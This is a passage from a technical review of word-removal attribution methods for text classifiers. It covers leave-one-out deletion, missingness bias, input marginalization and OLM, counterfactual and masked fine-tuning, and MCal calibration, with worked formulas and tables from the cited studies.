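| Full text | 87.83 | 90.92 | 69.10 |
| One token deleted | 84.31 (−3.52) | 86.00 (−4.92) | 68.00 (−1.10) |
| One token replaced by BERT | 85.63 (−2.20) | 86.06 (−4.86) | 68.86 (−0.24) |
| Many tokens deleted for LIME | 71.45 (−16.38) | 65.18 (−25.74) | 51.25 (−17.85) |

Pham and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out texts do little harm by being unnatural, and they question whether realistic replacements are needed. Their results are compatible with the larger effects that Hase and colleagues found, because Hase and colleagues removed several tokens from a typical example even at their lowest removal rate.

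The small drops in accuracy rule out some severe failures. For example, the imaginary classifier that labels all broken text negative would get most positive reviews wrong after a deletion. If about half the reviews are positive, its accuracy would fall by tens of points rather than 3.52.

But accuracy depends only on the predicted label, while an attribution score depends on the probability. If a deletion lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.98 to 0.70, the accuracy in the table stays the same, even if this happens in thousands of examples. The word's score is 0.28, or 4.4 in base-2 log-odds, and all of that could come from how unusual the shortened text is.

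The drop in accuracy also reflects both lost evidence and distribution shift. Deleting "not" from "the film is not good" should change the label to "positive", so a classifier that gives that answer is correct about the new text but is marked wrong against the original label. Some of the 3.52-point drop must come from such cases, so the harm from unfamiliar text could be smaller than the figure suggests.

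Comparing deletion with BERT's replacements does not separate the two causes either. On SST, replacement lowers accuracy by 1.32 points less than deletion does, perhaps because the text stays natural. However, BERT often puts back the original word, and an unchanged text cannot lower accuracy. The large drops for LIME are equally ambiguous, since a text that has lost half its words has also lost a lot of evidence.

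### Missingness bias

The shift caused by removal may differ from text to text, but sometimes it has a consistent direction. Jain and colleagues introduced the term missingness bias for systematic distortions of a model's predictions caused by the way features are removed. In their image experiments, they measured how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes, how often they changed, and how closely the new label was related to the old one. The ResNet-50 predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes at first, but after removal they became concentrated on a few unrelated ones.

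Sridhar and colleagues give the bias as a formula, which they credit to Jain and colleagues and to other earlier work. Let P(c) be the share of original inputs that the classifier assigns to class c, and P′(c) the share after each feature has been removed at random with some fixed probability. The missingness bias is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

D(P′ ‖ P) = Σ P′(c) log(P′(c) / P(c))

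The sum runs over all classes. If a sentiment classifier labels 50 per cent of the original reviews negative but 70 per cent of the edited ones, the bias is 0.7 × log(1.4) + 0.3 × log(0.6), or about 0.08 with natural logarithms. If the shares stay the same, the bias is zero.

This measure suits a classifier that drifts towards one label, but it can miss other changes. If the edit turned every positive prediction negative and every negative one positive, the shares would still be half and half and the bias would be zero. The measure also excludes changes in confidence, because it counts only the predicted label for each input.

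A value above zero also does not always indicate a defect. Suppose a classifier labels 9 per cent of comments toxic, which is the true share, and we remove every word from each comment. With no words left, the best label for every comment is "not toxic". The formula gives log(1/0.91), or about 0.09, even though the classifier could not have chosen better labels.

Sridhar and colleagues find that the bias grows with the share of features removed, so their calibration method, MCal, works best with a separate correction for each removal rate. In their language tests, they used a Llama model and replaced up to 90 per cent of the words with a placeholder string. Deleting one word probably causes much less bias, but it could still affect the scores of individual words.

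### A constant offset

In the simplest case, deleting any word introduces a bias that lowers the log-odds of the target class by the same amount. This adds a constant to every score, just as a filler that lowers every prediction equally would.

With an offset of 0.5, the scores change as follows:

| Word | Unbiased score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | −0.4 | 0.1 |

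The ranking and the differences between the words' scores are the same. But C now seems to count for the target class, although it actually counts against that class. A's score also falls from fifteen times B's to five times B's, and a rule that highlights every word scoring above 0.5 would now include B.

The sign of the offset depends on the target class. If deletion favours "negative", it adds 0.5 to every score when the target class is "positive" and subtracts 0.5 when it is "negative". Three words with the same unbiased scores would therefore score 2.5, −0.3 and −0.9 in a negative review. Someone who compared the two reviews would conclude that words matter more in positive ones, although the whole difference would come from the bias.

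Such an offset would barely change accuracy, because only predictions with a probability close to 0.50 would switch labels. For example, lowering the natural log-odds from 3 to 2.5 reduces the probability only from 0.95 to 0.92.

In practice, the offset probably varies from word to word, because deleting a verb usually damages a sentence more than deleting an adverb. If the offset were 0.1 for B and 0.9 for C, their measured scores would be 0.3 and 0.5, and C would move above B. A would fall below B only if B's offset exceeded A's by more than 2.8.

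## Averaging over plausible replacement words

A filler such as [UNK] is unfamiliar to the classifier, and a familiar, ordinary word adds its own meaning. In 2020, two research groups proposed replacing the word with many ordinary words in turn and averaging the predictions. Kim, Yi and colleagues called their method input marginalization, after the statistical term for averaging over an unknown quantity (*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*). Harbecke and Alt called theirs OLM, from "occlusion" and "language modelling".

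### Input marginalization step by step

Input marginalization (IM) scores word i as follows:

1. Replace the word with [MASK] and run BERT as a masked language model. For every entry u in its vocabulary, BERT gives a probability p(u | rest) that u belongs in that position, given the rest of the text.
2. Put a candidate u in the word's place, which gives the text x[u], and run the classifier on it. Repeat this for the other candidates.
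3. Average the classifier's probabilities for the target class, with p(u | rest) as the weights.
4. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original prediction.

The average is

Mᵢ = Σᵤ p(u | rest) · f(x[u])

and the score, in base-2 log-odds, is

log₂( f(x) / (1 − f(x)) ) − log₂( Mᵢ / (1 − Mᵢ) )

Only the language model receives the [MASK] token. The classifier receives complete texts of the original length. The average gives most of the weight to replacement words that fit the context.

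Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." Their classifier gives the sentence a probability of 0.979. Replacing the comma with [PAD] lowers this to 0.890, so the comma scores 2.53 in log-odds, although it has no bearing on whether the film is fun. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977 and with "not" gives 0.457, but "not" is very unlikely there, and BERT assigns it a weight of only 0.002. If every other candidate left the prediction at 0.979, the average would be 0.978 and the comma would score about 0.07.

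The method averages the probabilities before taking the log-odds, and this order affects the score. Suppose f(x) is 0.9999, and the classifier gives 0.9999 for candidates with nine tenths of the weight and 0.01 for the rest. The average probability is 0.90, so the word scores 10.1. If we averaged the log-odds instead, it would score 2.0. A few unlikely replacements that change the prediction can therefore give a word a very large score.

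### The likelihood cut-off and the cost

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so the full sum for a 20-token review takes about 610,000 runs of the classifier. Deletion takes 21. Kim and colleagues therefore keep only the candidates whose likelihood exceeds a cut-off and divide the sum by the total likelihood of those candidates, so that the weights still add up to one. (Their printed algorithm omits this division, which would make the average too low and every score too high.) They compared several cut-offs with the full sum:

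| Candidates kept | Average number per word | Correlation with the full sum |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood above 10⁻⁶ | 3,186 | 0.9999 |
| Likelihood above 10⁻⁵ | 791 | 0.9999 |
| Likelihood above 10⁻⁴ | 171 | 0.9988 |
| Likelihood above 10⁻³ | 33 | 0.9928 |
| The 1,000 likeliest | 1,000 | 0.9958 |
| The 100 likeliest | 100 | 0.9823 |

The chosen cut-off of 10⁻⁵ still requires about 15,800 runs for the 20-token review. A cut-off of 10⁻³ needs only 33 candidates per word and comes closer to the full sum than a fixed list of 100. A cut-off adapts to the number of plausible words at each position, which ranges from one or two to hundreds.

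Pham and colleagues used only the ten most likely words, which reduces the number of runs to about 200. On average, these words account for 81 per cent of the probability on SST-2, 90 per cent on e-SNLI and 92 per cent on MultiRC. Pham and colleagues report that the shortcut did not change their conclusions, but its scores correlated with those of the original method at only 0.72 on SST-2. Their results for IM are therefore based on rather different scores from those that Kim and colleagues examined.

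### Sampling instead of summing

OLM uses the same average but estimates it by drawing 100 words from BERT's distribution and classifying the resulting texts. It subtracts probabilities rather than log-odds, so the scores lie between −1 and 1. The two methods would rank a text's words in the same order if their averages were equal, because log-odds rise with probability. Any difference in ranking therefore comes from the random draws or the cut-off.

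Harbecke and Alt list the words that BERT most often proposed to replace "forced" in "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". These words account for 43 of the 100 draws in the average. The most frequent, "familiar", was drawn nine times and gives the odd phrase "familiar, familiar and thoroughly condescending". The classifier's probability of "negative" stayed close to 1 with this replacement and with "cold", "low" and "quiet". It fell below 0.001 with "warm", "beautiful", "nice" or "wonderful", although the text still ended in "thoroughly condescending".

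Over the 43 draws, the probability of "negative" averages 0.55. The original prediction was close to 1, so "forced" would score about 0.45 on these draws alone. Most of the replacements give a probability close to 0 or 1 rather than near the average. For such cases, Harbecke and Alt propose a second measure, OLM-S, the standard deviation of the predictions over the replacements. For the listed draws it is 0.48, just below the maximum of 0.5. With a spread this wide, an average over 100 draws has a sampling error of about 0.05, so small differences between OLM scores may be due to chance.

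OLM-S measures how much the choice of word at a position could matter, while the OLM score measures how the actual word compares with the average choice. OLM-S does not depend on the actual word, because BERT never receives it.

### The properties of OLM

Harbecke and Alt argue that an explanation method should follow from stated principles instead of from experiments, and they show that OLM has four properties:

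- **Class zero-sum.** The scores of a word for all the classes add up to zero. The class probabilities add up to one for the original text and for every replacement, so their differences cancel.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, because the method uses only outputs.
- **Linearity.** If a model's output is a weighted sum of other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
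- **Sensitivity-1.** A word's score equals the change in the prediction when the method occludes the word. This is true by definition.

They introduce the first property themselves and prove that it rules out completeness, the requirement that the scores of all the words add up to the prediction. Complete scores would add up to one over all classes, because the class probabilities do, but the first property makes this total zero. Integrated Gradients uses a different definition of completeness, in which the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction. This definition is compatible with the first property because these differences also add up to zero over the classes.

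Plain deletion also has all four properties when we subtract probabilities, so they are no reason to prefer OLM. IM lacks two of them because it uses log-odds. It is not linear, and with three or more classes its scores for a word need not add up to zero.

The argument for OLM over deletion is instead that we should study a classifier only on texts that people might plausibly write. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that a language model can still produce a grammatical sentence that makes no sense for the task, and that sometimes the grammar is wrong too.

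### Splitting a deletion score in two

We can relate the average to deletion by adding Mᵢ to the deletion formula and subtracting it again:

f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ) = [f(x) − Mᵢ] + [Mᵢ − f(x₋ᵢ)]

As before, x₋ᵢ is the shortened text with the gap closed. The first bracket is the IM score in probabilities, the quantity OLM estimates. It compares the actual word with a typical word in the same position. The second bracket compares a typical word with no word.

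Take "smartest" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", with invented numbers again. The classifier gives the full line a 0.90 probability of being positive and the line without "smartest" 0.55. Suppose BERT proposes five words:

| Word in the position | Likelihood | Probability of "positive" | IM score of this word | Deletion score of this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
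| latest | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.18 | 0.03 |
| funniest | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| smartest | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| worst | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.71 | −0.50 |

The weighted average of the probabilities is 0.76. The deletion score of 0.35 for "smartest" is therefore the sum of 0.14, the difference between "smartest" and a typical word, and 0.21, the difference between a typical word and none. More of the score comes from having some word there, usually a superlative, than from that word being "smartest".

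The last two columns apply to lines that contain the other words instead. In every row, the deletion score is 0.21 higher than the IM score, because the second bracket doesn't involve the original word. At any one position, both methods give the same difference in score between two words. But their zero points differ by an amount that varies with position, so they can rank the words of a line differently.

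The table also shows that IM can give a low score to a word most people would call neutral. "Latest" scores −0.18 because this position usually contains praise. Kim and colleagues see this kind of comparison as an advantage. In a review that called a film a bit disappointing, IM scored "bit" as evidence against the negative label, since stronger words such as "very" could have been there. Replacing the word with [PAD] did not capture this.

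The second bracket includes the meaning of the typical replacement words as well as the effects of broken grammar and shifted positions, so it isn't just the error in the deletion score. Only the OLM scores gave "forced" a high value in the "condescending" line, so deleting the word must have changed the prediction much less than replacing it did. If the deletion score was close to 0, the brackets are about 0.45 and −0.45. These values could arise even if the shortened text didn't confuse the classifier, because "familiar and thoroughly condescending" is still negative, while "warm" and "beautiful" add praise that neither the original nor the shortened text contains.

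### Words that the context gives away

Pham and colleagues object that IM gives little credit to predictable words, however much the classifier uses them. We can derive the effect by separating the original word from the other candidates. Let q be the probability that BERT gives to the original word, and r the average prediction over all the other candidates. Then

Mᵢ = q · f(x) + (1 − q) · r

and the score in probabilities is

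f(x) − Mᵢ = (1 − q) · (f(x) − r)

The factor 1 − q depends on the text and the language model but not on the classifier. If BERT gives the original word a probability close to 1, the factor is close to zero and so is the score.

One of their examples is an SNLI pair in which people prepare "hot air balloons" for takeoff in the first sentence and cars for racing in the second. The balloons are a large part of why the sentences contradict each other. But when each word is masked in turn, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, "air" 0.9877 and "balloons" 0.9628. Each word is predictable from the other two, so none of them can score more than 0.04 on a probability scale, even if the classifier's decision depends entirely on the phrase.

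This is common. Pham and colleagues masked single words and checked whether BERT's first choice was the original:

| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored, all words | 49% | 59% | 65% |
| Restored, words that people marked as important | 41% | 43% | 69% |
| Average likelihood of the restored word | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Multiplying the first row by the third shows that the original word's average weight is at least 0.40 on SST, 0.48 on e-SNLI and 0.55 on MultiRC. A typical "removal" therefore gives about half the weight to the unchanged text. BERT restores important words less often than other words on SST and e-SNLI, which weakens the objection for short texts, but slightly more often in the long passages of MultiRC.

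Whether the low scores are a fault depends on what they are meant to measure. If BERT's probabilities are right, Mᵢ is the output we should expect from the classifier when we know every word but this one, and the difference between f(x) and Mᵢ is what we learn about the output from the missing word. Harbecke and Alt interpret their scores in much this way, as the value of the information that a word adds for the model. Someone who has read "people prepare ___ air balloons" learns almost nothing from "hot", so under this interpretation a score near zero is correct.

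The IM score does not measure how much the classifier relies on a word. For example, a classifier might label a text positive if it contains the word "stone" and negative otherwise. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stone" a probability of 0.976. The IM score of "stone" is therefore 0.024, although the classifier uses nothing else in the review and the deletion score is 1.

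Predictability can also distort comparisons between parts of an input. Across 500 explanations of an LSTM's predictions on SNLI, Kim and colleagues found that words in the second sentence scored twice as high as words in the first. They suggest that the LSTM had learned to concentrate on the second sentence. IM would produce the same pattern if BERT could more easily restore the words of the first sentence, so we would need the restoration rates for both sentences before accepting their explanation.

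### Randomizing the last layer

Pham and colleagues also tested whether the scores change when the classifier does. They replaced the weights of the final classification layer with random ones, which destroys what that layer learned, and scored the same texts again. An explanation of the classifier should change considerably. They used three classifiers for each dataset:

| | Deletion | IM |
|---|---|---|
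| Scores that changed sign, SST-2 | 71.41% | 62.27% |
| Scores that changed sign, e-SNLI | 56.07% | 49.57% |
| Average change in size, SST-2 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Average change in size, e-SNLI | 0.26 | 0.16 |

IM changed less on every measure, partly because of its formula. Randomization changes f(x) and r but not 1 − q, so a word that BERT can easily predict gets a small score, measured in probability, from both the trained and the randomized classifier. Pham and colleagues found this for "hot" and "air", whose scores stayed close to zero through three randomizations.

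The percentages of changed signs are weaker evidence than they appear. If the old and new scores were unrelated and half of each were positive, 50 per cent of the signs would change. The figure also depends on how many scores are positive, so a higher one does not mean that a method is more sensitive. For instance, if the scores were unrelated but 80 per cent were positive before randomization and 20 per cent afterwards, 68 per cent of the signs would change. The percentages also vary a lot, with a spread of 17 to 22 percentage points around each average.

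How much the scores change in size depends on how large they were initially. On SST, the average absolute score was 0.22 for deletion and 0.17 for IM, so we would expect somewhat smaller changes from IM. On e-SNLI, however, both averages were 0.15, and the IM scores still changed less. This supports the claim that IM scores respond less to the classifier, but it doesn't show that they are insensitive to it.

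### The claimed limit of 0.19

Pham and colleagues conclude from the average likelihood of a restored word, about 0.81, that no such word can score more than 0.19 under IM. If scores are measured in probabilities, this is right for a word whose likelihood is exactly 0.81, because its score is 0.19 × (f(x) − r) and f(x) − r cannot exceed 1. Since 0.81 is an average, the limit is higher for some words and lower for others.

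But IM subtracts log-odds, and Pham and colleagues define it that way too. On that scale, the score is highest when every other candidate reduces the probability to 0, so that Mᵢ = q · f(x). The highest possible score is then

log₂( (1 − q · f(x)) / (q · (1 − f(x))) )

This grows without limit as f(x) approaches 1. With f(x) = 0.9999 and q = 0.81, it is about 11.2. The other columns of this table use BERT's likelihoods for "stepping" in the "stepping stone" review and for "hot":

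| f(x) | q = 0.81 | q = 0.9793 ("stepping") | q = 0.9997 ("hot") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.74 | 0.28 | 0.004 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 1.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.9999 | 11.20 | 7.73 | 2.00 |

When the classifier is very confident, even "hot" can score 2. Fine-tuned BERT classifiers are often this confident, and several of the SST-2 examples that Pham and colleagues show have probabilities above 0.99.

Rescaling the scores could still produce a limit of 0.19, depending on the method. The paper says that all scores lie between −1 and 1, and the averages of 0.22 and 0.17 fit that range. But the raw IM scores it prints for sample sentences go up to 11.7, and it describes no step that converts them to that range. Dividing by the largest absolute score in each text is a common choice, but it would let a predictable word reach 1 by having the highest score in its text, so the limit of 0.19 would not follow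 from this method either.

The objection holds even without the limit, because predictable words still drop in the ranking. Suppose f(x) is 0.9999. BERT gives one word a likelihood of 0.98, and every other candidate for its position reduces the classifier's probability to 0. BERT gives a second word a likelihood of almost 0, and its replacements reduce the probability only to 0.95 on average. The averages are 0.98 and 0.95, so the second word ranks higher, with a log-odds score of 9.0 against 7.7, even though replacing it would usually make little difference and any replacement for the first word would reverse the prediction.

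### Changing the replacement distribution

One remedy is to exclude the original word and average over the others, which gives f(x) − r. Pham and colleagues reject this, arguing that the other words together have a likelihood of almost zero, so the resulting texts would be as implausible as those IM was meant to avoid.

That is true of "hot", where the next candidate, "compressed", has a likelihood of 0.0001. It is less convincing for a word with a likelihood of 0.81, because the other candidates share the remaining 0.19 and may include several natural choices. We could exclude the original word when its likelihood is moderate, and report that no plausible alternative exists when its likelihood is close to one.

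Excluding the original word still leaves near-synonyms among the replacements. In the balloon example, BERT's second choice for "balloons" is "balloon". In another SNLI pair, its next choices after "equipment" are "machinery" and "hardware". Replacing a word with a near-synonym tests whether the classifier needs that exact word, but not whether it uses the word's meaning.

The effect of near-synonyms may also appear in training. In *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement*, Chen, Jiang and Tu (2024) trained BERT models to give higher IM scores to words that people had marked as important than to other words. With one training example for each of seven kinds of request to a voice assistant, accuracy rose from 65.71 per cent to 70.61 with replacements chosen by BERT and to 73.32 with random words from the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues suggest that BERT's replacements often preserve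 the request's meaning, so the extra training teaches the model to give up a correct answer. They base this explanation on one example, and the overall advantage of random words across their twelve test settings was less than half a percentage point.

Kim and colleagues found that when they gave every word in the vocabulary the same weight as a replacement, the highlighted words no longer made sense as reasons for the prediction. Weighting words by their overall frequency helped only slightly. They got the best results by training BERT's masked language model on SST-2 for two more epochs before using it to supply replacements. In their examples, this lowered the score of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321.

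Kim and colleagues present these lower scores as an improvement, since neither word should reveal much about a reviewer's opinion. But the classifier was the same in both cases. A language model trained on film reviews probably predicts "film" and "movie" more easily, which by itself would lower their scores. An IM score therefore depends on both the classifier and the language model, and a report of IM scores should name both.

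### Averaging in generative models

A generative model can supply its own replacement probabilities. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, the 2026 paper that compares a response's probability with and without knowledge of a prompt token, averages over every token in the vocabulary. A decoder predicts each token only from the ones before it, so the method uses Bayes' rule to take the later part of the prompt into account. The weight of a candidate u is proportional to

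p(u | earlier tokens) × p(later tokens | earlier tokens, u)

The method then computes the probability of the original response with each candidate in the prompt and takes the weighted average. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's original probability to this average. It doesn't depend on a second model such as BERT, but a predictable token still cannot score high, because the average includes the original token with weight q. The average is therefore at least q times the original probability, and the score is at most log(1/q), which is 0.21 for q = 0.81 with natural logarithms. Unlike with log-odds, this limit holds however confident the model is.

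The researchers tested eight models, from 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. Scores near zero occurred mostly where the rest of the prompt left little doubt about the token. The limit guarantees this in part, at least for positive scores. The researchers report the entropy of the replacement probabilities beside each score to measure this doubt. If a score is near zero and the entropy is low, the token was easy to predict from its context, and the score is little evidence of whether the model used it. If the entropy is high, many different tokens could have been there, and the response was about as probable with a typical replacement as with the original. Reporting the entropy would also make IM scores for classifiers easier to interpret.

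A negative score means the response would have been more probable, on average, with other tokens in that position. In one prompt, a one-billion-parameter Llama model gave a confused answer to a question about a passage on the Cassini space probe. The token "age" in the heading "Passage" had a negative score, and the model preferred "entence", the end of "Sentence". When the researchers changed the heading to "Sentence", the model gave a coherent answer, and it gave the same answer with the nonsense word "Passentence". They had to run the edited prompts to establish this, because the score only suggested which edit to try.

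In the researchers' own tests, the scores were usually at least as faithful as those of five other methods. However, the tests used only seven prompts, and the method needs a lot of computation because every prompt token requires a pass over the whole vocabulary. The researchers expect that limiting the sum to the most probable tokens would reduce the computation, as the cut-off did for IM, but they have not tried it.

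*LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write one fluent text for each combination of removed words, instead of averaging over several. It instructs the model either to keep the label with neutral wording or to move the text towards a different label. The paper reports more stable and plausible explanations than with random changes or unrestricted rewriting. But with a single replacement, the score again depends on which one is chosen, and that choice mattered greatly for "forced". The instruction to keep the label can also lower a word's score directly, because it favours replacements that leave the prediction unchanged.

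*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a single fixed [MASK] token for each language model. The paper acknowledges that every masking method has weaknesses and chooses this one because it is standard for text. A fixed token requires only one run per edited prompt, but the scores then depend on how each model responds to its token.

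## Training or calibrating a model for missing words

We can keep the same replacement rule and change the classifier, either by training it on texts with missing words or by correcting its outputs.

### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues proposed counterfactual training in 2021. For every text in a training batch, the program adds a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. Ideally, the copies would lack the words that an explanation method removes, but finding those words can take thousands of runs per text, so the program removes tokens at random.

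The researchers tested the effect on BERT classifiers for SNLI, with ten models for each of four replacement rules. They left out averaging over sampled words because it was too slow to train with. After they removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than with standard training. The differences between the rules almost disappeared, apart from a gap of 2.23 points between the attention mask and zero vectors at 80 per cent removal. But each rule had its own models, so this doesn't show that a single classifier would give a word the same score under all four rules.

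They also compared standard and counterfactual training on six datasets, using the attention mask. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points the predicted label's probability fell after a search removed the tokens that mattered most. Each figure is an average over removing 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, counterfactual | Fall, standard | Fall, counterfactual |
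|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 | 85.08 | 87.95 | 86.18 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 | 92.43 | 56.28 | 49.25 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 | 73.76 | 72.78 | 47.80 |
| FEVER | 89.66 | 89.72 | 37.72 | 24.07 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 | 57.35 | 56.31 | 38.71 |
| MultiRC | 68.96 | 67.76 | 39.95 | 26.96 |

Counterfactual training lowered accuracy on full texts by 0.7 points on average. It also made removing the most important tokens less damaging on every dataset, and much less so on the four with long documents. On SNLI, the change was bigger when the classifier could attend only to a few selected tokens. The best selections kept the label's probability slightly above its full-text value with standard training, but left it 14.16 points below with counterfactual training.

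Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had distorted the standard models' results, because a subset of words that drives the probability to 0 or 1 is easier to find when the model has never learned from such texts. The smaller falls may also have occurred because the training rewarded the classifier for giving the original label after most of the evidence had been removed.

### The old label as a target

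Feng and colleagues trained their models to be uncertain about shortened examples, whereas counterfactual training keeps the original label. But training on original labels also teaches a model to be uncertain when the remaining words fit both labels. Suppose "the film is [MASK] good" occurs ten times among the training copies, eight times from positive reviews and twice from reviews that had "not" in the gap. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.80. With enough data, the classifier therefore learns the probability of each label given the remaining words, as the ideal model f* would.

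In real training sets, most masked texts appear only once, with a single label, and a large network can memorize which remaining words go with which label. It may then stay confident about a text that no longer supports any answer, and the missing words will get scores that are too low.

Deletion creates a further conflict because it doesn't mark the gap. Suppose the data contain eight positive reviews reading "the film is good" and two negative ones reading "the film is not good". If the program deletes "not" from both negative reviews, the classifier receives "the film is good" ten times, labelled positive eight times and negative twice. The best probability of "positive" is again 0.80, but the classifier must now also assign it to the eight genuine positive reviews. If a standard classifier gave those reviews 0.98, the training would have made it worse on ordinary text. A [MASK] token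 or an attention mask avoids this conflict because the masked text differs from any complete text.

We can check for memorization on texts kept out of training. If the classifier gives a label a probability of about 0.80 on each of a set of shortened texts, about 80 per cent of them should have that label. If only 60 per cent do, the classifier is too confident about incomplete text. Standard models seem to fail these checks. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) report that models systematically give unreliable probabilities for the edited inputs that explanation methods use. They prove that this harms the explanations and propose recalibrating the probabilities.

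### Masked fine-tuning

Counterfactual training removes at least half of the tokens from every copy of a training text. For a twenty-token review, the classifier trains on the complete text and on copies missing ten or more tokens, but never on a copy missing just one, which is the kind of text that leave-one-out produces.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, close this gap with masked fine-tuning. They leave half of each batch unchanged. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and replace that share of the tokens with [MASK]. Within this masked half, about one in 20 of the 20-token texts and one in 300 of the 300-token texts have exactly one masked token.

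They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets with five seeds each. Performance on complete texts did not fall, although training took about twice as many epochs. Masking texts in the whole batch instead of half of it lowered performance and often kept training from converging, so the unmasked half is necessary. With the larger RoBERTa, even masked fine-tuning failed on two artificial reasoning tasks in up to three of five runs.

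Madsen and colleagues also masked every token, leaving the classifier only the length of the text. A sensible classifier should then do at least as well as one that always chooses the most common label. Classifiers trained with masked fine-tuning reached that level, but those trained with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

Nobody knows how accurate the classifier should be on partly masked texts, so a statistical test called MaSF was used instead. It compares the network's internal vectors for these texts with those for randomly masked validation texts. Because random masking may not resemble masking the most important words, the test was run separately for each attribution method. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since the test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that an input is familiar. The test also flagged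 fully masked texts in a few datasets where the classifier's accuracy was fine.

Masked fine-tuning trains a classifier on texts containing [MASK], but not on texts with a word deleted and the gap closed. The classifier's attribution scores should therefore also be computed by replacing words with [MASK].

### A different model

Deletion scores from a retrained classifier describe that classifier rather than the original. Hase and colleagues used this point against Hooker's objection, but it also limits their own remedy. Even if two models are equally accurate on full texts, we can't assume that a deletion score from one applies to the other, as Feng and colleagues' retrained models illustrate.

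The objection has little force if the developer trains the classifier on text with missing words from the start and deploys that same classifier. Both research groups recommend this. They object to using a separate model only to produce or judge explanations. For example, if a spam filter has blocked a message, a retrained copy of the filter can't show which word the sender should delete.

### Correcting the outputs with MCal

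Retraining is also impossible when a company offers a model only through an online service. Sridhar and colleagues therefore leave the network unchanged and add a small correction to its logits. Their method, MCal, is meant to remove missingness bias, the systematic shift in predictions that removing features causes. If z is the list of logits for an edited text, the corrected logits are

u = Wz + b

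With m labels, W is a table of m × m numbers and b a list of m numbers. A task with four answer options needs 20 numbers in total, and in the researchers' timing tests the fitting took at most five seconds. They chose W and b so that the corrected prediction for an edited text matches the label k that the model gave to the full text. For one text, the cross-entropy loss is

log Σ exp(u_c) − u_k

where the sum runs over all labels c. This loss is convex in u, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has no false minima. Because the network is frozen, z is fixed for each text and u depends linearly on W and b. Replacing u by a linear function keeps the loss convex, and so does averaging over texts. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a poor solution, as it can when we train the whole network.

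However, a convex loss may have no lowest point. If no words are missing, the target is the label that already has the highest logit. Multiplying all the logits by 2 improves the fit, and multiplying them by 100 improves it more. In that case, the size of the correction depends on when the program stops, which was after 5,000 steps in the main experiments.

With two labels, we can see what the correction does to leave-one-out scores. Let dᵢ be the log-odds after removing word i. If the correction uses only the difference between the two logits, the corrected log-odds are

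a · dᵢ + c

for some numbers a and c. In the earlier example of a constant offset, words A, B and C had measured scores of 3.5, 0.7 and 0.1. Setting a to 1 and c to 0.5 reduces each score by 0.5 and recovers the unbiased values of 3.0, 0.2 and −0.4.

As long as a is positive, though, the correction cannot change the order of the words, because it applies the same increasing linear function to the score of every shortened text. It therefore cannot fix an order that is wrong because removing one word damages the grammar more than removing another. The ranking can change with three or more labels, or with methods such as LIME that combine texts with different numbers of missing words.

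### One correction for each removal rate

The bias grows as more words are removed. Suppose removing 10 per cent of the words lowers the log-odds by 0.1 and removing 90 per cent lowers them by 2. A single correction of 1 would be far too large at 10 per cent and too small at 90 per cent. Sridhar and colleagues therefore fitted a separate correction for each removal rate from 0 to 90 per cent, in steps of 10, and applied the one for the rate closest to the text's own.

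Sridhar and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA and MedMCQA, two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, and replaced removed words with the string UNKWORDS. The table gives the missingness bias they reported, averaged over the removal rates. Zero means the model chose each answer as often as it did for the full questions.

| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.161 | 0.189 |
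| Deleting tokens instead | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Attention mask instead | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Retraining | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.157 | 0.781 |
| Platt scaling | 0.095 | 0.113 |
| MCal | 0.001 | 0.009 |

Deletion had slightly less bias than UNKWORDS on one dataset and clearly more on the other, so closing the gap left by a removed word did not reliably reduce bias in this decoder. The attention mask had less bias than both on each dataset, and MCal reduced bias by far the most.

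The comparison with retraining gives MCal an advantage, because MCal used a separate correction for each removal rate, while retraining used a single model for all rates, trained on texts missing about half their words. In an appendix, Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal typically does worse than retraining when it also uses one correction for all rates.

The figure of 0.781 for temperature scaling is probably a mistake. This method divides all the logits by the same positive number, so the highest logit stays highest and the model chooses the same answer. Its bias should therefore equal the uncorrected model's, as it does on all three of the paper's tabular datasets.

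MCal's low bias scores also follow partly from how it works. At the best fit, the constants in b make each answer's average corrected probability equal to its share of the original predictions. The bias measure compares nearly the same two quantities, so a score near zero is little evidence that the individual answers are right.

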